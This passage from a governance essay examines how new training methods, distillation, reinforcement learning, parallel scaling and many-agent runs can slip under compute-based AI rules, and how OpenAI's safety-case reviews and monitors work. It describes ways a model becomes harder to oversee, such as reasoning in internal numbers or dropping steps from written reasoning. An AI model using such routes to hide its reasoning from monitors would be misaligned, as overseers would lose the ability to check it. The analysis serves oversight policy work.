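- **Monitoring.** The monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

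Someone else on the team then writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The people responsible for the run have to reply. Next the case goes to senior reviewers, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer can veto the run. The executives in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews.

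Approval can also lapse if staff discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. They then have to start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. Ifeng adds a requirement to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into the training data or scoring of other models. Otherwise, a bad run could affect later models even after the company had stopped it.

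The vetoes are a real constraint because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. But all the reviewers named work for a company that loses money and time when training stops. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. The same objection applies to a decision to train. However, OpenAI's guidelines open safety cases to internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check them.

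A written dissent is useful only if its author can safely be frank. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company fired them abruptly and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if the fear is as widespread as they say, the dissents may become too guarded to be much use. Anthropic's policy includes some protection. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions.

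It is also unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI could enforce the guidelines. California can hold a large developer to the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI issued these guidelines as a post on its website and described them as early. Unless OpenAI adds them to its SB 53 framework, a missed dissent or an overruled veto would probably not break the law.

### Would they catch a small run with a new method?

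OpenAI's guidelines come closest to making algorithmic novelty a trigger for review. They apply to any "frontier" reinforcement learning run, meaning one on the most advanced models, however little compute it uses. A run that applied an untested reinforcement learning method to a leading model would need a safety case, even if it added only 1% to the model's training compute.

The guidelines would not cover the run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example if it were a pretraining run. If it were a reinforcement learning run on a smaller model, the company would first have to decide whether that model counted as frontier. A powerful new method makes that decision harder, because the model might become one of the most advanced only as a result of the run.

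Even when a run needs a safety case, reviewers still have to notice that its method is new. None of the three areas of evidence is specifically about novelty. Whoever writes the dissent could raise it, and a good dissenter probably would, since a change of method can undermine the other evidence. For example, OpenAI says its monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that also read any available written reasoning. Engineers may have to rebuild the detectors for a new architecture, and the investigators lose evidence if the model writes down less of its thinking. Korbak and colleagues already mention an investigation into why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

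In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, advised developers to prefer architectures in which a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A company can act on this before training, when the design is still easy to change, and the advice makes as much sense for a small run as for a large one. But a company that chooses a different architecture doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone.

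On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability limits that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first shared check would cover monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model had reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

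A better pretraining method lowers perplexity even if the run uses little compute, so this trigger could catch an efficient small run that a compute threshold would miss. The company would have to forecast perplexity before training or measure it during the run. Perplexity is also a poor measure of gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks and may not improve the prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI has not yet specified the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass the monitoring check.

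## How a new method can slip past a compute count

The laws in Europe and the three American states count raw training compute, C. Effective compute, E, which OpenAI and Anthropic used in their early policies, also takes in the gain from better methods:

E = C × A

The compute multiplier, A, is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance. Suppose a company plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The run would perform as well as a run at that threshold without the better methods if A = 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10. It would need a multiplier of 100 to match a run at the American threshold of 10²⁶.

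The reference date for the multiplier matters. If A is 10 relative to the methods of 2024, the run produces a model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, which may be far behind the best models of 2026. To match a competitor that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP today, the company needs a tenfold gain over that competitor's current methods.

A method can escape the count most simply by using less compute. It can also shift work into reinforcement learning, or into the computation a model does while people use it. Or it can make the model harder to oversee without changing its abilities.

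### Methods that need less compute

A recent case is close to the worked example. In September 2026 Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published results from its own pretraining method. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that Magic's model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. It also reports that a run ten times larger, on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP, beat every open model in the comparison. A run of that size is below all four legal thresholds.

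Magic compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Much of the test material was private code that should not have been in any model's training data. Magic also extracted the test documents with different software from what it used for its own training data, because a model can learn the quirks of one program and look better than it is. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores.

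The comparison covers only open models after pretraining, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release theirs in that form. A low loss also doesn't show how good a model would be at hacking or biology. But if the 50-fold saving held at larger scale, Magic would need only 2 × 10²³ FLOP to match a run using DeepSeek's methods at the European threshold.

A company can also save compute through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" that already exists. A 2025 critique of compute-based policy by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Compute rules typically count the student's training but not the teacher's, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

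### Work that moves out of pretraining

According to Epoch AI, pretraining took up 90–99% of a model's training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. More compute then meant a larger model trained on more data, and such a model was fairly reliably more capable. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises writing long solutions to hard problems, weakened the link between compute and capability.

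Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch AI argues that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question rather than from training.

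A reinforcement learning run that adds a tenth to a model's pretraining compute can easily fit under a threshold. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 9.9 × 10²⁴ after such a run, still below the European threshold. The laws do count reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, regardless of how much it improves the model.

This gap may shrink as companies use more compute in the later stages of training, since a compute count works worst when a technique is new and still uses little compute. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training started at a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, one tenfold increase would bring it up to that amount. Growth that fast can't last long, but while it does, it pushes more models over the compute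 threshold.

Other compute escapes the count more completely. Companies train separate reward models to grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and may generate millions of answers to do it. OpenAI researchers credited this kind of grading for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Epoch AI found that the compute behind reward models went uncounted. Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The European rules count it, but President Biden's executive order did not. Models can now also build practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules, and it's hard to say how much of that work belongs in a FLOP total.

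Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways to gain capability while staying under a threshold:

- fine-tuning a model after its main training
- reusing an existing model to help train a new one
- expanding a small trained model into a larger one, which costs less than starting afresh
- spending more compute than usual each time the finished model answers a question

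The four laws count all later training, which deals with much of the first problem but not the last, the compute used to run the model. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. A model with 10¹² parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write a million tokens about one problem. Five million such problems would take 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, but none of that compute would count unless the developer used the answers for training.

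Tools add capability to a model without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which connects a model to files and other software. A compute threshold applies only to the model, even though people use it together with these tools.

Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative predicted much of this in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that new capabilities came mainly from scaling up pretraining. Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute" would cover reasoning models. The European Commission later interpreted the phrase broadly, to include compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but not compute spent on ordinary use of a model.

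The change was large enough to show up in general measures of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times steeper. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so the data can't show which mattered most.

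### Methods that make a model harder to oversee

Suppose a company replaces a model that writes out its reasoning with one that reasons in internal numbers and gets the same test scores for the same training compute. Effective compute stays the same, but the company has lost one way to notice if the model is planning something it shouldn't.

This change affects the evidence that the model's behaviour is safe but gives the model no new capabilities, so a trigger based on capability would miss it too.

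A new method can change a model's behavior without changing its architecture. For example, a scoring rule that rewards short answers could teach a model to leave steps out of its written reasoning. The rule might apply only during a brief reinforcement learning run, which would add very little to the compute total. Cases like this are the strongest argument for a novelty trigger, because counting compute more accurately would not reveal them.

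### How fast methods improve

Lawmakers could handle steady savings by lowering the threshold from time to time, so the pace of algorithmic progress matters. The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that allowed efficiency to improve over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to efficiency multiplying by about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

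*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, compares this with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, studied the price of running models and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To reach their estimate of about three, they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. The result mostly reflects efficiency gains in running models, which need not equal the savings in training them.

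Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, counting better data as well as better algorithms. The highest figure, a factor of 60 a year, comes from a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what another model can already do. Commenters on the post noted a problem with recent comparisons. A reasoning model can do less computation in training and more when it answers, so a method that only moves computation out of training would appear to reduce the total.

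At a constant annual rate, the time until a 10²⁴ FLOP run equals one at the European threshold varies a great deal:

| Annual gain | Basis | Time to a multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 27 months |
| 3× | Price of running open models | 25 months |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 20 months |
| 10× | Upper part of Epoch AI's range | 12 months |
| 60× | Catch-up estimate | 7 months |

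The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would have improved about thirteenfold by December 2026, and a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would then match one that used 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act came into force. Revising the threshold every year or two could keep up with that rate, but not with a sixtyfold improvement each year.

Averages also hide that some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The gain might be 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. A company that measured it in the small run would expect a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be worth 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the method, well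 under the European threshold. It would actually be worth almost 2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this pattern in a separate paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other published innovations brought the total to under 100. Most of the remaining gain came from the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The advantage of transformers grew with compute, so the historical average includes at least one architecture change whose value small runs would have badly understated.

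Better data may matter more than architecture or algorithms, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of public data and public training recipe from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the usual estimates, as one would expect if some gains appear only at scale.

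Patel and Han argue that new architectures and algorithms were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. Their largest runs were a million times smaller than one at the European threshold. Still, their result raises a problem for a novelty trigger, because a company could get a large multiplier by filtering its data better, and few people would call that a new training method.

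### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders have rarely had data on how quickly a leading company's pretraining improves. OpenAI released some on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) also proposed that AI developers adopt the measure for shared safety standards. He sees the many techniques of modern AI mostly as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data.

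The record uses log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity measure in OpenAI's proposed capability limits. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

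Two days later, METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plotted 13 models by release date, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The paper fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

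The record doesn't reveal how much of the drop came from new methods. In a simple scaling law, loss depends on effective compute:

loss = floor + k ÷ (C × A)ᵃ

The floor, k and the exponent a are constants that researchers fit to past runs. A tenfold rise in compute and a tenfold multiplier lower the loss by the same amount, so only someone who knew each model's training compute could tell which had lowered it. The law also predicts diminishing returns, and Cotra and Denain note that someone relying on it would expect a slowdown.

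In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks an ordinary explanation for the acceleration should be considered first and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied the research it had accumulated all at once, and then used its spare computing capacity for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the March model as the result of two years of research. gw's explanation is a guess, though it fits the timing. If it's right, the acceleration may fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. It would also mean that a jump can come from many modest improvements that nobody had combined at full scale before.

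Periods when loss stayed flat are just as relevant to compute counts, because capability can still rise. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

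The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were and the flat stretch would look flatter. OpenAI also acknowledges its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

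Two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December, Techkoll reported. Models differ in loss and also in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, and getting better at using tokens can raise test scores while loss barely moves. OpenAI may have made most of its gains in one of these ways before 2026 and more of them in the other since.

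Anthropic's record, published on 4 December, also appears to show a faster fall in 2026, though a less distinct one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but warns that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, or to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

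### The largest runs are already over the line

None of this matters much if dangerous runs are big enough to cross the thresholds anyway. GPT-4 and similar models had already exceeded the European threshold when Caputo wrote in early 2025. If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI used an untried architecture for its next leading model, the law would cover the run with or without a novelty trigger. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute, and it defends compute counts on much the same practical grounds as Heim and Koessler.

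This reply is convincing for the largest pretraining runs and for most small experiments. A trial run of 10²¹ FLOP would need a multiplier of 10,000 to equal a run at the European threshold, and nothing in the record suggests that one new method could supply it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a multiplier of only 10, which Magic's results make plausible. Even then, the model might only equal one that other companies built two years earlier. For the 10²⁴ run to equal a current competitor's run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its method would need a hundredfold advantage over those in use today.

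That leaves a fairly narrow band of pretraining runs, perhaps within a factor of 100 below the threshold, where a better method could produce a model that should be scrutinized but isn't. Short reinforcement learning runs on models that are already among the best are more likely to cause this problem. They don't need a large multiplier because the starting model is already strong, and no law requires the developer to review a new method before such a run begins.

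For large runs that the law does cover, reviewers can't use a compute count to distinguish an untried design from a familiar one of the same size, as in the Sable example. A novelty trigger would add no models to the list here, but it would show reviewers which ones to examine differently and which old evidence to distrust.

Caputo suggested that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation, along with data and the compute that models use after training. Epoch AI's article raises the possibility of regulating the organisation as a whole instead of each model. Such a rule could cover every training run at a leading company, including the short ones, without anyone having to calculate a multiplier. But it probably wouldn't cover a start-up with an unusually efficient method.

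## Parallel scaling

Sable became more capable the more machines it ran on. Researchers use "parallel scaling" for two real techniques that work a little like this. In the first, a developer builds the parallelism into the model, which processes several versions of the same input side by side and merges the results into one prediction. In the second, the developer leaves the model unchanged and runs many copies on one problem, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with about 10,000 AI agents. Parallel streams inside a model add to its training compute, so a compute threshold can detect them, but extra copies of a finished model add no training compute.

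### Parallel streams inside one model

*Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (Chen, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes ParScale, a method that builds the parallelism into the model. Chen and colleagues took the idea from image generators, many of which process each request twice, once normally and once with a deliberately degraded input, and combine the outputs. They suspected that this works mainly because it doubles the computation.

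ParScale makes P copies of the input and gives each copy its own learned prefix, a short block of numbers placed before the text at every layer. The copies, or streams, pass through the same parameters at the same time. A small extra network sets the weight of each stream's prediction for each token, and the model outputs the weighted average. Each stream adds only about 0.2% to the parameter count. Other ways of varying the input worked about equally well, so the number of streams was what mattered.

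The team trained models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 4.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight streams. Each model saw 42 billion tokens of either Python code or general text. The results fit this law closely:

loss = floor + (b ÷ [N × (1 + k × ln P)])ᵃ

N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm, and the floor, a, b and k are fitted constants. Adding streams lowers the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by 1 + k × ln P. For code, k is 0.393, so eight streams give

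1 + 0.393 × ln 8 = 1 + 0.393 × 2.08 = 1.82

A model with 1.6 billion parameters and eight streams should therefore match an ordinary model with 2.9 billion. With the other constants for code (floor = 0.691, a = 0.189, b = 1.13 × 10⁷), the law predicts a loss of 1.041. The measured loss was 1.038, compared with 1.082 for an ordinary model of the same size and 1.045 for one with 2.8 billion parameters. On general text, k is 0.334, and using eight streams is equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by 1.70.

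Coding ability rose more than the loss would lead one to expect. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams averaged 39.1% on coding tests, almost the same as an ordinary model with 4.4 billion parameters. On general tests it roughly matched only the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues conjecture that parameters mainly help a model memorise, while computation mainly helps it reason. If so, a reviewer who looked only at loss would underestimate the effect on programming and mathematics.

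The main benefit of ParScale comes when people use the model. A chip that generates text for one user spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and ParScale does more calculation with each parameter fetched. Chen and colleagues estimated that, handling one request at a time, the 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams would need 1/22 of the extra memory and add 1/6 of the delay of an ordinary model enlarged to the same performance. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many requests together, so a company that serves millions of people from data centres has less reason to adopt the method. Chen and colleagues recommend it for phones, cars and robots.

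### ParScale's effect on training compute

ParScale with P streams does about P times as much calculation per token in training. Training an ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Using eight streams raises this to 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. An ordinary 2.9-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss with 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a quarter as much as the eight-stream model. A company that used ParScale throughout training would therefore cross a compute threshold sooner than a competitor training an equally good ordinary model.

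This assumes that the company counts every stream. The rule of thumb has no term for P, so a company that applied it carelessly might estimate 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run with eight streams when its chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵. The first figure is below the European threshold and the second is above it. Estimating from the hardware would avoid the mistake.

A version of the method that uses less compute is harder to detect. Chen and colleagues trained a model normally on 1 trillion tokens and added the streams only for a final stage of 20 billion tokens. With eight streams, that stage took about 16% as much compute as the first. The model scored 38.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 28.7% for a model trained on the same data with one stream. If the law's factor of 1.82 also holds here, an ordinary model would need about 1.6 times the compute to match the result. The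 compute count would miss this gain, but it is small next to the tenfold gain that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs to match one at the European threshold.

Developers can also add ParScale to a finished model. Chen and colleagues froze a Qwen model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained only the prefixes and the merging network. The model's coding scores still improved. An operator could then change the number of streams while the model was in use, so its abilities would partly depend on a setting that might change after the review.

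### How far the gains might go

Under the fitted law, each doubling of P, the number of streams, adds the same amount. The table extends the law to 64 streams and to 200,000, the number of GPUs in the Sable story.

| Streams | Equivalent increase in parameters (code) | Equivalent increase in parameters (general text) | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27× | 1.23× | Yes |
| 4 | 1.55× | 1.46× | Yes |
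| 8 | 1.82× | 1.70× | Yes |
| 64 | 2.64× | 2.39× | No |
| 200,000 | 5.80× | 5.08× | No |

If the real "parallel scaling law" holds up to 200,000 streams, running that many would take 200,000 times the computation but give only the same gain as making the model about five or six times larger. The real law would then be far weaker than the fictional one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether gains stop at some point above eight streams, or whether another design could make them grow faster.

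Their own theory gives a different answer from the fitted law. It treats the streams as a group of forecasters whose errors partly cancel when averaged. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks by the factor

(1 + (P − 1) × ρ) ÷ P

where ρ is the correlation between the streams' errors. If ρ is 1, all the streams make the same mistakes and averaging achieves nothing. The team estimated ρ at about 0.89 for code. If it stayed there as P grew, eight streams would already deliver seven-eighths of all the improvement that any number could bring. This version fits the measurements slightly worse than the logarithmic law, but both fit well, and they disagree more and more as P grows.

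*EvoDuet* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific discovery, describes a program that fitted a formula like ParScale's to results with up to four streams. The formula predicted the losses at eight streams almost exactly. This is encouraging for using small pilots to predict results with more streams, although the test extrapolated by only one doubling.

Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) tested ParScale independently in *BatchParScale*, training small models on simple children's stories. The loss was 1.711 for an ordinary model, 1.023 with four ParScale streams and 1.268 with eight. They suspect that the loss rose with eight streams because some had collapsed into copies of one another or the model was underusing them. The drop with four streams is much larger than any that Chen and colleagues saw, so other differences in the set-up may have contributed. In a separate test, ParScale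 lowered the loss of an existing 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model after brief further training. These results support the claim that parallel streams help, but not that the benefit grows smoothly with P.

Nobody has published a test of ParScale near the scale of the leading models. The 1-trillion-token experiment used about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the European threshold. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) reuses ParScale's results to compare ways of fitting scaling laws, but doesn't replicate them. No company is known to have used ParScale in a leading model.

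ByteDance's *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) describes another kind of parallelism, in which a model sends each token through the same layers more than once and runs the second pass for one token at the same time as the first pass for the next. Two passes raised the average test score from 34.7 to 39.7, while the delay per token rose only from 4.8 to 4.9 milliseconds, compared with 9.4 without the overlap. The model still does about twice the calculation, which a reviewer would miss by asking only how many streams it has.

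### Many agents on one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and keep the best or most common answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this parallel inference scaling, to distinguish it from letting one copy think for longer. The gains can be large. *VerilogMonkey* (2025) reports that a model sampled up to 512 times beat the reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing code for chip design.

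Extra attempts are much less useful if nobody can tell which one is right. Chen and colleagues compared ParScale with beam search, which tracks several candidate answers and keeps the one the model rates most probable. With eight candidates, beam search lowered the GSM8K score from 28.7% to 22.5%. Parallel attempts work better in mathematics and programming when a proof checker or test suite can identify the correct answer.

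OpenAI's agents worked together, not just in separate attempts, to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches.

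Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and later used its coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

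Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

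Like other use of a model, this work falls outside the training-compute count. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it used 1 trillion parameters for each token, the calculation needed to write the output would be about

2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This estimate leaves out the compute used to read messages and files, which might well be larger, but it is only a fortieth of the European threshold. Even a law that counted this kind of use toward the training compute total would probably not have flagged the effort, although the effort solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

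Reinforcement learning on teams of agents would be different, because every copy's attempts would contribute to training. About 40 sessions of this size would reach the European threshold, even before counting the compute used to update the parameters. OpenAI does not mention special training for teamwork in its account.

Sable produced a little over 1 trillion vectors in its sixteen hours, about nine times the number of tokens OpenAI's agents wrote about Navier–Stokes, so the scales in the story and the real case are close enough for a meaningful comparison. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. The agents averaged more than eight messages a second, too many for people to have read them all, so most of that monitoring must have been automatic.

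### What changes when copies coordinate

The Navier–Stokes run doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI was using a much stronger model than before and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. The agents had the Euler result to build on, and the researchers had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Nobody has published a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem.

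Smaller experiments mostly find that returns diminish. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent answers a team really produces:

effective agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. The formula is the reciprocal of the ParScale theory's averaging factor, since correlated copies add little in either setting. When agents debated hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85, so 30 agents were worth only 1.2 independent ones, and 10,000 would also be worth 1.2.

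Communication between agents sometimes made teams less diverse. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, while 30 that revised their answers without seeing each other's were equivalent to about 6. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

These were mostly small models answering short questions, and the formula measures variety rather than success. OpenAI's agents could divide up a long problem and build on each other's partial results, so agreement between them does less harm. Still, given these findings, it makes sense that OpenAI gave groups different tasks and approaches.

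A team's performance also depends on how developers organise it. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, added copies of one model that worked in sequence and found that performance didn't rise steadily, because coordination took up more of the effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that most models completed more tasks in total when a team grew from 10 agents to 20, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that a central coordinator improved performance by 80.9% on tasks that agents could split up. Errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. A reviewer could therefore infer little about a team's performance from the number of agents alone.

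Pilots can provide some of the missing information. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of up to five agents to predict the results for teams of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. But 10,000 agents is more than 300 times as many as 30. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating that far. Across 1.5 million coordination events, most chains of agents reacting to each other were small and a few were very large. The large chains weren't necessarily harmful, but a short pilot could easily miss them.

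Copies might also coordinate better if developers trained them to share information as they worked. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) reports that parallel answers were more accurate when they could influence one another than when they were independent, at every team size tested above one. The streams in BatchParScale can also exchange internal states, and its loss was slightly lower than ParScale's. But when one stream needed a specific fact that only another had seen, the trained language models often did little better than chance. A reviewer could not tell from an average improvement in loss whether the copies could share what they knew.

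One objection to the Sable story is that engineers would first find a weak version of parallel scaling, which they could measure on small runs. The ParScale experiments support this objection. The use of agents developed much faster. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, heard the rumour on 1 September and had its proof on 5 September. A review finished before training began could have examined the model's design, but it would have covered a team of 10,000 agents only if someone had asked how many copies the company might run together.

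## Latent reasoning, and its arrival in a leading model

Sable was also unusual in reasoning mostly in lists of numbers instead of words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or neuralese. They have built small models that do it to varying degrees, and in September 2026 a news report described a limited form in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, though the company attributes this to causes other than the architecture. No law or published company policy required a review of the design before training.

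### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which performs one round of calculation. To produce a token, the model turns the text so far into vectors and passes them up through the stack. Each layer can use the results of lower layers for earlier words, but not the results of higher layers. The number of layers therefore limits the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last. A model with 100 layers may do billions of calculations for one token and still be unable to carry out 1,000 steps that have to happen in order.

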